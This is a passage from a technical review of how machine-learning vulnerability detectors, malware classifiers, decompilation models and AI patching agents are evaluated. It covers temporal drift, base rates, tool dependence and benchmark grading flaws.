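| Memory-bounds errors in general (CWE-119) | 500 | 0.566 | 59.6% |
| Double free (CWE-415) | 106 | 0.655 | 55.7% |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 240 | 0.566 | 54.2% |

Use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, had the lowest accuracy despite 1,636 training examples and a middling distance from the training data. Null-pointer errors were easier, even though they were much further from that data. This is probably because spotting a use after free requires following a piece of memory from its release to its next use, which may be in another function, whereas a write past the end of a buffer is often visible in a few lines. Training on more of the same short snippets may not help much.

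An overall score therefore depends on the mix of flaws in the test set. If half of a company's flaws were out-of-bounds writes and half were uses after free, the best guess from the table would be 63% accuracy. If all were uses after free, it would be 54%. Buyers can do this calculation when developers publish accuracy by weakness type, though it assumes that accuracy within each type stays the same on new projects. All seven types were in the training data, so the table does not measure accuracy on types the model was not trained on.

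### Other kinds of software

Model rankings may not hold across larger changes, such as moving from phone apps to blockchain programs. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) reports that Kouliaridis and colleagues compared 11 general-purpose language models on four benchmarks, which covered Android apps, software for connected devices and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). No model was best on all four, and the researchers recommend choosing a model according to the type of software.

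That advice is sensible, but the absence of an overall winner is weak evidence that the rankings really change. If all 11 models were equally good and luck decided each benchmark, the chance of one model winning all four would be 1 in 1,331. The lack of an overall winner is therefore consistent with several nearly equal models as well as with models that have distinct specialities. Distinguishing the two would require the scores and their margins of error, or the correlation between the rankings. A model that comes second on every benchmark may be a better choice than one that wins on Android and fails on smart contracts.

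There is very little public evidence on private company code, mainly because firms don't publish their vulnerabilities. Mock, Forrer and Russo (2025), in *Cross-Domain Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vulnerability Detection on Open & Industry Data*, tested how well CodeBERT transfers between one company's code and open-source code, in both directions. Models trained on the company's code detected flaws accurately in that code but did worse on open-source projects. Training on open-source code improved detection when the researchers discarded some of the harmless examples to balance the classes.

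Results from one company can't establish how well open-source training works for others. But because the model did worse on open-source code, a good score on a firm's own held-out functions doesn't justify selling the model to another firm. The same score may be the right evidence for using the model inside the firm, provided that the new code comes from the same projects and people.

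## Later data and realistic proportions of flaws

A random, balanced test does not reproduce the conditions in which a firm will use a detector, even if the firm runs it only on code from the same projects and developers as the training data. The firm will scan code written later than the training data, and few of the functions it scans will be vulnerable.

### Training on the future

Randomly splitting a collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 lets a classifier train on malware from 2018 and then be tested on malware from 2014. A detector in use in 2014 could not have learned from programs that did not exist yet. This unfair advantage is large for malware because it comes in families of related programs. A random split usually puts some members of each large family in the training set, whereas a deployed detector must also detect families that appeared after it was trained. *Research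 Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that random and time-ordered splits measure different things, and that only the time-ordered split matches deployment. A time-ordered split requires a dataset with dates.

Malware also changes because its developers react to detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, presumably to see whether the tools flag them. They also swap one system call for another or alter the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components. The Android trojan SoumniBot disguises its manifest to evade detection. A successful malware detector therefore helps make its own training data obsolete. Vulnerable code does not change in response to detectors, though libraries and coding habits still change.

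### TESSERACT's constraints

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, extended a 2019 study that set out three conditions for a realistic test of a malware classifier:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless samples must date from the same time. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by which Android functions they call.
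3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in real use. For Android, the team chose 10%, based on estimates that ranged from 6% to 16%.

They also proposed a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarises a series of monthly scores. If F(k) is the score in month k and the test lasts N months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [F(k) + F(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. AUT is an average of the monthly scores, with half weight for the first and last months. It does not show whether scores rose or fell, so a detector that stays at 0.5 gets the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2.

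Kan and colleagues applied these rules to DREBIN, a simple linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. In tenfold cross-validation on 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, covering all five years of data, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin had 0.84. The team then trained both detectors on apps from 2014 alone and tested them on each later month.

| Test period | DREBIN, AUT of F1 | DeepDrebin, AUT of F1 |
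|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 months | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The two tests differ in the amount of training data as well as in age, because cross-validation gave the detectors about four times as many apps to train on. But when the team retrained the detectors every month on all the apps so far, AUT rose to 0.79 and 0.82. The cross-validation scores were therefore far too high for a detector that nobody updates, but only slightly too high for one whose owner labels every new app and retrains it monthly.

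Breaking the second condition does not always raise the score. DREBIN's F1 was 0.30 when the malicious and harmless apps came from different periods, compared with 0.47 in the realistic setting. The share of malware had a more predictable effect. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, both detectors reached 0.98 in cross-validation.

### How fast detectors age

Later research has adopted these rules. *DRMD* (2025), for example, uses all three conditions and AUT to evaluate a malware detector. However, the rate of decline varies widely between datasets.

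For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a gradient boosting classifier.

| Test data | F1 | Malware found | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.59 | 49% | 1.9% |
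| 2018 to 2025 | 0.47 | 36% | 1.3% |

The detector's false alarms did not increase, so an owner who monitored only these would not have noticed that it was missing almost two thirds of the malware. F1 dropped sharply in 2017, recovered between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again in 2024. Malware was scarce in the 2017 and 2024 samples, which lowers F1 even if the detector stays the same. Scarcity does not lower recall, so the fall in recall from 98% to 36% is better evidence of drift.

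LightGBM's score dropped much less on API Graph, an older collection of Android apps. Its F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 after one year and was 0.68 over the following four years. Scores can also be more stable on other file types. Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for Windows programs and 0.97 for PDF files, though the PDF test lasted only ten weeks. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the score of a standard classifier called EMBER fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and the end of 2024.

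Both Android studies may underestimate the difficulty. They label apps by how many virus scanners flag them and leave out those flagged by one to three, which Kan and colleagues put at about 9% of AndroZoo. These apps are probably the hardest to classify, and a deployed detector has to handle them too.

### Labels that arrive late

In vulnerability datasets, the labels are also newer than the code. Until somebody discovers a flaw, developers treat the function as safe, and the patched version that datasets use as an example of safe code does not exist. Splitting the data by the code's date can therefore still give the model labels that nobody had at the time.

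Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, rebuilt four datasets year by year to remove this hindsight. For each year, they trained five models on the vulnerabilities published by then. They tested the models on held-out functions from the same period and on vulnerabilities published the following year.

On Linux, the extra year made little difference to recall. Four of the five models changed by less than 1.5 points on average, and CodeBERT improved by 7. On the data behind VulDeePecker, LineVul's recall fell by 36 points and its precision by 48. Those data cover many programs, so the next year's flaws probably came from less familiar code as well as later code. Ievtushenko and colleagues tested the two effects separately and found lower accuracy on new projects than on later flaws in familiar projects.

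Paramitha and colleagues also checked whether the models improved as more past data became available. Only one of 40 statistical tests found a significant upward trend, so they concluded that most of the models are not learning. That conclusion is too strong, because some of the tests had almost no chance of finding a trend. Poppler, one of the four datasets, had at most five yearly results. Five results in random order rise every year or fall every year in 1.7% of cases, so a test for trends in either direction would not count even an unbroken rise as significant at the study's cutoff of 1.25%.

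### From Lab to Reality

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained four vulnerability detectors (Devign, ReVeal, LineVul and VulBERTa) on each of four datasets, then tested them on other datasets and on recent flaws. Juliet consists of synthetic test programs, the Devign dataset of functions from two projects, and BigVul and ICVul of functions from security fixes. The table shows LineVul's F1 scores. The last row is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

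| Trained on | Juliet | Devign | BigVul | ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Devign | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| BigVul | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| ICVul | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Flag every function | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

In 11 of the 12 tests on a dataset it wasn't trained on, LineVul did no better than flagging everything, and in the twelfth it did only slightly better. It also did not beat that baseline on held-out data from Devign or ICVul when trained on the same dataset. The datasets differ in their projects, labels, age and proportion of flaws, so these results can't show which difference matters most.

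To test models on recent flaws, Lu and Lagaisse built VentiVul from 200 vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onwards, half in Linux and half in Chromium. It contains all 13,326 functions they could extract from the affected files, of which 263 (2%) are vulnerable. They ran the versions of ReVeal and LineVul trained on each of the four older datasets on it. F1 ranged from 0.03 to 0.09, while flagging every function as vulnerable would score 0.04. No version classified both the vulnerable function and its patched counterpart correctly in more than 5.4% of pairs.

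The rarity of flaws explains very little of this drop for the LineVul model trained on BigVul. If its error rates had stayed the same as on BigVul, its F1 on VentiVul would still have been close to 0.9. Instead it was 0.07, because recall fell from 86% to 35% and the false-positive rate rose from about 0.2% to 18%. New projects don't explain the drop, since BigVul also includes Linux and Chromium.

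The age of the training data may partly explain the drop, as BigVul ends in 2019. LineVul's in-distribution score was also inflated, since a classifier using only word counts reached 0.86 on the same dataset. Separating the two effects would require testing on older Linux and Chromium flaws collected in the same way as VentiVul. LineVul may also have learned to associate Chromium's style with vulnerability, because it caught at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium flaws but for none of the Linux flaws.

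Four language models without special training did no better. Their F1 was at most 0.05 when unreadable answers counted as wrong. They had 16 to 32 billion parameters, were released between June 2024 and April 2025, and had to give only a verdict on a single function. The result is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### The base rate

Let r be a detector's recall, f its false-positive rate and π the base rate. Then

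precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If 5,000 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so its precision is 0.95. If only 100 are vulnerable, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.15.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | False alarms per correct alarm |
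|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 56 |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 1%, half of its alarms would be correct only if its false-positive rate fell to 0.9% with no loss of recall.

A model can have high accuracy and still find almost no flaws. In Lu and Lagaisse's tests, VulBERTa had an accuracy of 94.4% on BigVul but an F1 of 0.002. About 94% of BigVul's functions are benign, so a model can get that accuracy by flagging almost nothing.

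The right base rate depends on what the user scans. The base rate of flaws is 46% in Devign, 6% in BigVul and 2% in VentiVul, which covers only files known to contain a flaw. The rate in a whole codebase is much lower.

### Real-Vul

*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on whole codebases. Its dataset, Real-Vul, covers the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in BigVul. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions, the fifth fixed most recently, and 913,249 other functions from the same projects, so 0.12% of the functions in it are vulnerable.

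LineVul, trained on BigVul, had a precision of 96% and a recall of 84% on BigVul's held-out data. On Real-Vul, its precision was 1% and its recall was 90%. It raised 114,629 false alarms there, about 115 for each correct alarm.

The formula can separate the effect of the base rate from that of other factors. On BigVul, LineVul's scores imply a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. On Real-Vul, the false alarms are 12.6% of the functions not known to be vulnerable. The middle rows below change one factor at a time.

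| Error rates from | Base rate from | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul (6%) | 96% |
| BigVul | Real-Vul (0.12%) | 31% |
| Real-Vul | BigVul (6%) | 31% |
| Real-Vul | Real-Vul (0.12%) | 1% |

Each of the two factors divided the odds that an alarm is correct by about 50. A developer who knew the true base rate and adjusted the BigVul result for it would have predicted a precision of 31%, which is still 30 times too high.

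The false-positive rate probably rose because BigVul's benign functions all come from commits that fixed a vulnerability, while Real-Vul includes ordinary code from everywhere in the project. The 90% recall is probably inflated, because Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul and LineVul was trained on a random 80% of BigVul, which probably included most of them.

Some of the false alarms may be real flaws that nobody has reported, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues call the other functions "uncertain". But even if one in a thousand of those functions had a flaw and LineVul flagged all the flawed ones, its precision would still be below 2%.

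The paper's figures do not all agree. It gives LineVul an AUROC of 58% on Real-Vul, but a recall of 90% with a false-positive rate of 12.6% implies an AUROC of at least 79%. For the other three detectors, the accuracy does not match the number of false alarms. The calculation for LineVul is therefore only a rough guide.

### Retraining

Retraining recovers the most, but it needs new labels. To measure how many, Kan and colleagues retrained the classifier each month after labelling the apps it was least certain about and adding them to the training set.

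| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over 48 months | DREBIN, AUT of F1 | DeepDrebin, AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, gave almost half the gain from labelling all of them. The team cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. Setting doubtful apps aside for a person to check was less efficient. It raised DREBIN's AUT only to 0.54 and left 29,391 apps to check.

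The experiment assumes that correct labels are available within a month. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that labels typically arrive late in practice, which also makes it hard to tell from a detector's errors when it needs retraining. For vulnerabilities, the delay can be years.

Retraining on representative code also helped on Real-Vul. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained LineVul on the older part of Real-Vul, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions, its precision on the newer part rose from 1% to 11%, with a recall of 99%. They then added copies of vulnerable functions padded with code that never runs, so that the model would rely less on particular words. Precision rose to 37% and recall fell to 65%. These gains were measured on later versions of the same ten projects.

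### Adjusting thresholds and weights

Most detectors score each input and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. If a stricter threshold lowered the recall of the detector in the base-rate example to 0.60 and its false-positive rate to 0.005, its precision at a base rate of 1% would rise from 0.15 to 0.55. It would then miss 40 of every 100 flaws instead of 10.

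A new threshold helps only if vulnerable or malicious inputs still tend to get higher scores than safe ones. In Haque and colleagues' test, LightGBM still scored a random malicious app above a random harmless one 78% of the time on average on data from 2018 to 2025. With a lower threshold, it would therefore have caught more than 36% of the malware, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

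Choosing the threshold requires recent labelled data. Researchers sometimes use the test data for this, but *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that doing so gives a detector information that nobody has before deployment.

Reweighting corrects for a change in the proportion of vulnerable functions. If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, its owner can multiply each function's odds of being vulnerable by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. A function with a 90% probability of being vulnerable on balanced data has odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, its odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The correction needs no new labels if the owner knows the new base rate. However, it assumes that vulnerable and safe functions each look the same as before. That assumption failed on Real-Vul,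 where the false-positive rate rose about fiftyfold.

Developers can also change the proportion of malware in the training data. Kan and colleagues chose the share that worked best on the last four months of the training year, which was 55% for DREBIN and 20% for DeepDrebin. Over 48 months, this raised AUT from 0.50 to 0.51 for DREBIN and from 0.49 to 0.53 for DeepDrebin. DREBIN caught 2,842 more malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms. The method depends on those four months resembling the years that follow. It also only changes how much the existing examples count, so it cannot add examples of malware families that appear later.

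## Results tied to one tool

Monthly retraining helps a model keep up with new code, but the model can still fail on familiar code if one of the tools around it changes. A tool can affect a result in three roles. It can produce the model's input, as a decompiler does when it turns a compiled program back into C-like text. The model can also use a tool itself, for example by running a compiler to check its own patch. Finally, a tool can grade the output, as a test suite does when it determines whether a patch counts as correct. A published score often covers only one choice of tool for each role.

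### One function, four inputs

Take a small C function that adds up a list of packet lengths:

```c
int total_length(const int *lengths, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += lengths[i];
    return total;
}
```

A compiler can translate the loop with almost no optimisation (the setting `-O0`), which stays close to the source, or rearrange it to run faster (`-O2`). Suppose the developer also strips the program, which removes the names. An analyst then opens it in Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, or IDA Pro, a commercial one. The table shows, slightly simplified, what the loop typically looks like in each case.

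| | Ghidra | IDA Pro |
|---|---|---|
| `-O0` | `for (local_c = 0; local_c < param_2; local_c = local_c + 1) local_10 = local_10 + *(int *)(param_1 + (long)local_c * 4);` | `for (i = 0; i < a2; ++i) v3 += *(_DWORD *)(4LL * i + a1);` |
| `-O2` | `do { iVar2 = iVar2 + *param_1; param_1 = param_1 + 1; } while (param_1 != piVar1);` | `do v3 += *a1++; while (a1 != v2);` |

All four versions return the same total, but a model that reads text receives four different inputs. At `-O2`, the compiler replaces the counter with a pointer that moves through the list until it reaches the end. A vulnerability detector that had learned to look for a counter compared with a length would find that comparison only in the top row. The right answers for a name-recovery model also change, because the optimised program no longer has a variable that should be called `i`.

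Decompilers can also invent misleading names. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), IDA Pro used `n` for a variable that held the length of an IP packet header, and `v29` for another. It chose `n` based on the variable's type and the library function that used it.

### Compilers, optimisation levels and processors

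Researchers have studied these changes most closely in binary function similarity, the task of deciding whether two compiled functions do the same thing. An analyst can use a model built for this task to search a router's firmware for copies of a function with a known flaw, often without knowing which compiler the manufacturer used.

In *EXHIB*, Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) compared nine similarity methods on open-source programs. They compiled every program with four versions each of GCC and Clang, the two main open-source C compilers, at five optimisation levels and for three processor families. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a matching pair of functions scores higher for similarity than a non-matching pair. Each column heading shows what differs between the two functions in a pair.

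| Method | Compiler version | Optimisation level | Compiler, version and level | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| SAFE | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Trex | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| HermesSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Average of all nine | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

FCatalog compares raw bytes and uses no machine learning. It was nearly perfect when only the compiler version changed, but worse than chance when the processor changed, because different processors encode the same operation in different bytes. If it had been tested only across compiler versions, it would have looked as good as Trex, a neural network.

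A tool can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly in search. When the compiler, version and optimisation level all differed, SAFE had an AUROC of 0.83 but ranked the true match first in only 11% of searches, compared with 72% for HermesSim.

Fan and colleagues kept the training and test projects separate but compiled both sets with the same compilers, so these results do not show how well the methods would work on code from an unfamiliar compiler. They also used IDA Pro 7.6 to prepare the input for every method. They published its output so that others can repeat the comparison without buying IDA Pro, but doing so would not test the methods with another disassembler.

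HermesSim's near-perfect scores did not extend to programs that different people had written to solve the same contest problem. Its AUROC on these programs was 0.70, the same as FCatalog's. It was trained on only 2,322 functions for this test, compared with 1.25 million for the main one. But it scored at least 0.95 on malware after training on 3,669 functions, so a shortage of data probably isn't the whole explanation. It may have learned to recognise the same source code compiled in different ways, which is enough to find copied code but not the same flaw in independently written code.

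Compilers also inline functions, a change that no column in the table isolates. Inlining copies the body of one function into another that calls it, so a compiled function can contain code from several source functions. In *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built programs in 320 configurations, half of them with inlining. They trained most of their nine tools only on the half without inlining, and name it as one of the main remaining difficulties.

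Shi and colleagues also searched 58 real firmware images with unknown compilation settings for copies of 54 vulnerable functions. Combining several tools improved on the best single tool by 13.4%, because tools that read different representations of a program tended to fail on different functions. The team built its list of true copies by checking functions with the same name and the top 100 results from each tool. A renamed copy that every tool ranked below the top 100 would be missing from that list, so the measured recall may be too high.

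### Replacing the decompiler

*Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) presents AutoDecompiler, a language model that rewrites a decompiler's rough output as cleaner C, and tests it directly with unfamiliar tools. The main experiments use programs compiled with GCC and decompiled with IDA Pro. Further tests replace one tool at a time. The scores below are the average share of results that run correctly after recompilation.

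| Model size | GCC and IDA Pro | Clang and IDA Pro | GCC and Ghidra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 91.7% | 52.2% | 36.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 94.1% | 65.3% | 50.6% |
| 30 billion | 98.7% | 75.2% | 64.1% |

The largest model failed on 1.3% of the programs with the familiar tools and on 36% with Ghidra. It kept 65% of its original score and the smallest model kept 39%, so size helped. The paper concludes that changing the decompiler does more harm than changing the compiler. That was true of Ghidra and Clang, but testing one alternative of each kind isn't enough to establish a general rule. The model's input is IDA Pro's output, so it is not surprising that replacing IDA Pro did the most harm.

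*VulDec* tests a system that disassembles a program, uses one language model to turn the assembly into C, and uses a second to look for vulnerabilities in that C. The second model found 44% of the flaws in source code from familiar projects, but 28% in decompiled code from three new projects. Because both the projects and the form of the code had changed, the team also ran the second model on the original source code of the functions from the new projects. It again found 28%, which suggests that the unfamiliar projects caused the drop.

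The new test set had just over a thousand functions, of which about 30 (3%) were vulnerable. The detector found about 9 of these, and the margin of error on its detection rate is roughly 16 percentage points. Decompilation could have a moderate effect that this test was too small to detect.

When the team used Ghidra in place of its own decompiler, the detector's recall fell to 4%, or about one flaw, and its F1 fell from 0.19 to 0.03. The comparison put Ghidra at a disadvantage. Ghidra normally works on a whole program, but the team had only isolated functions in assembly and had to reassemble each one into a fragment first. The team's neural decompiler had also been trained to produce the kind of source code on which the detector was trained. The result is good evidence that the detector works poorly on Ghidra's output in this set-up, but not that Ghidra is a poor choice for detectors in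 general.

Name-recovery scores have similar limits. *DIRE* (2019) reports that its model recovered up to 74.3% of variable names exactly in programs for one processor family, x86-64. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites up to 84.15% for VarBERT, a later model. Both figures are the best results under any of the conditions tested, so neither predicts accuracy on a different decompiler's output.

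The training labels also depend on the decompiler. According to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), VarBERT's training data come from compiling each program twice, once with debugging information and once stripped, then decompiling both versions and matching their variables. The names in the first version become the labels for the second. But matching can fail. *Revisiting Deep Learning for Variable Type Recovery* (2023), which retrained a model called DIRTY on Ghidra's output instead of IDA Pro's, describes a variable named `cpu_flags`. Ghidra found the name in the debugging information but put the value in a separate, unnamed variable, `uVar1`, at another memory location, so a program could not easily match the two. Moving DIRTY to Ghidra therefore required a new dataset as well as retraining.

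The choice of decompiler can affect which shortcuts are available to a model. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026), the median malicious sample was 18% larger than the median harmless one when decompiled with Ghidra, and 56% larger with RetDec, another free tool. A classifier that relied partly on length would benefit more from RetDec's output, though neither difference reflects what the programs do.

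### One analyser supplies the alerts and the labels

In alert triage, the tool that supplies the input is a static analyser. Several studies of FindBugs, an analyser for Java, reported that a simple classifier could separate warnings worth fixing from false alarms almost perfectly. The classifier used 23 features, known as the Golden Features, such as file age and warning type. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, reproduced the result on nine projects and then investigated why the classifier performed so well.

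They found that five of the features leaked the labels the classifier had to predict. One, for example, measured how many warnings in the same file were worth fixing. The code calculated this using labels from two years in the future, including the label of the warning being classified. Many test warnings were also in the training data, because a warning that nobody had fixed appeared in both the older and the newer version of a project. The table shows the classifier's average F1 as the team corrected these errors, and the F1 of a rule that labels every warning as worth fixing.

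| Data | Classifier | Call everything worth fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Leaked features removed | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Both removed | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Duplicates removed, leaked features recalculated from past data | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The leaked features explain most of the drop. With both errors corrected, the classifier had a lower F1 than the rule. Its AUROC was 0.59, so it still ranked warnings slightly better than chance.

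The labels were unreliable too. The earlier studies had counted a warning as worth fixing if FindBugs no longer reported it two years later and the file still existed. FindBugs therefore supplied both the inputs and the labels. But a warning can also disappear when someone rewrites the code for another reason. Two of the researchers read 1,357 warnings that had disappeared and judged 49% worth fixing and 13% false alarms. They could not decide on the other 38%. Waiting four years instead of two raised the average share of warnings labelled worth fixing from 40% to 54%, and the classifier's F1 from 0.39 to 0.57. The rule's F1 also rose, from 0.43 to 0.67, so the classifier had not become more useful.

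Even a corrected score would apply only to FindBugs. Some of the model's features are FindBugs's own categories, such as its code for string comparisons that use the wrong operator. Another analyser has different categories and makes different mistakes, even if its alerts are converted to the same file format. Kang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each project. A company that uses another analyser would need to label a sample of that analyser's alerts before it could expect any particular accuracy.

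### Tools that the model operates

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it run commands and edit files. Its score depends partly on how well it can use the tools it has. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured this in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, using 112 security bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. In one experiment, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on every bug twice, once with instructions for building and testing the project and once without.

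With the instructions, the agent stopped the crash for 23 of 25 C and C++ bugs (92%), up from 18 (72%). The number that also passed the project maintainers' tests rose only from seven (28%) to nine (36%). The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, where most projects use the same standard commands. That is a plausible explanation for the difference between languages, but the C and C++ result comes from a single run.

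An example of the crash can help more than instructions if the agent can read it. For Go, where the example was a short program that called the faulty function, providing it raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95%. For C and C++, where the example was usually an unreadable data file, the share stayed at 92%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked a second model to check each command for safety. In Le and colleagues' set-up, these requests could not reach the second model, so the agent waited about two minutes before every command. Thirty commands would add an hour of waiting, and an agent that ran out of time would look like one that could not solve the problem. In another case, an agent with web search fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Neither outcome fairly measures the model's ability to repair code.

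The choice of scaffold may matter too. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in two scaffolds each on 213 repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% in Claude Code and 47.9% in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% in OpenAI's Codex and 58.2% in OpenHands. With 213 tasks, a nine-point difference is close to what chance could produce, so these figures don't establish that Opus does better in Claude Code.

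*Decaf* (2026) tests how well a decompilation system works with a different compiler. The system generates several possible decompilations, recompiles them and uses a neural network to pick the best. It normally assumes access to the compiler that built the original program. When it used Clang for programs built with GCC, the network still helped on real stripped programs, where 70.5% of its choices worked correctly, compared with 59.1% for a single attempt. On other test sets, choosing the candidate to which the language model assigned the highest probability worked much better than using the network, and on one set the network's choices were very poor. The effect of changing compilers varied so much between test sets that a good result on one would have been misleading.

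### Tools that grade the output

Many tests of automatic repair run the patched program on one input that used to crash it, and count the patch as correct if the program no longer crashes. Shen and colleagues use a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, to show how this method can give the wrong result. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one case it used the wrong limit and left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have.

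The developers corrected the limit in the compiler, while an AI agent added a check where the crash occurred. Its patch stopped that crash, but similar calls elsewhere could still crash. If the first argument was an array, the program would continue with the wrong data and give a wrong answer without warning.

To catch such patches, Shen and colleagues generated more inputs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. They required the patched program to avoid every crash caused by the same flaw, produce the same output as a correctly patched version on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. The table gives the results for four of the eleven agents.

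| Agent | Original crash stopped | All related crashes stopped | Normal behaviour kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all eleven agents, the single-crash test gave scores 1.83 times as high as the full test. It also ranked the agents in the wrong order. GPT-5 led Gemini 3.5 Flash by 18 points on the single-crash test but trailed it by two points on the full test.

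These figures come from unusually difficult tasks. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, which was true of only 92 of the 300 tasks in an older benchmark, SEC-bench. The inflation on ordinary flaws is probably smaller. The full test can also pass a bad patch, because 20 minutes of fuzzing may miss some crashes, or fail a sound patch that handles an unusual input differently from the reference.

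Le and colleagues used tests that the maintainers had written for each fix. They ran three generations of Anthropic's models on their 112 bugs.

| Model | Crash stopped | Maintainers' tests passed | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

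One paper's figures contradict its conclusion that newer models have improved much more slowly on the maintainers' tests than at stopping crashes. From the oldest model to the newest, the pass rate rose by 16.9 points on the maintainers' tests and by 12.5 points for stopping crashes. The crash test overstated how good each model was but understated the progress between them, partly because scores near 100% had little room to rise.

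A patch can remove a flaw and still fail the maintainers' test. Le and colleagues discuss a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on certain mixtures of inputs. One possible patch rejects every suspicious mixture. It removes the crash but also rejects a call that PHP is supposed to accept, so it fails the test. Le and colleagues call a patch that breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all". That goes too far for a company under attack, which may prefer a rejected call to an exploitable crash, though it should know that the patch is a stopgap.

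The grading software can also reject good patches. In one case, the agent fixed the bug but added its own test to a file that the maintainers' test also modified, so the grader could not apply the maintainers' changes and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected about 32% of cases in one full run. Restoring the test files before grading solves the problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises buyers to ask vendors how they counted errors like these and which tests a patch had to pass.

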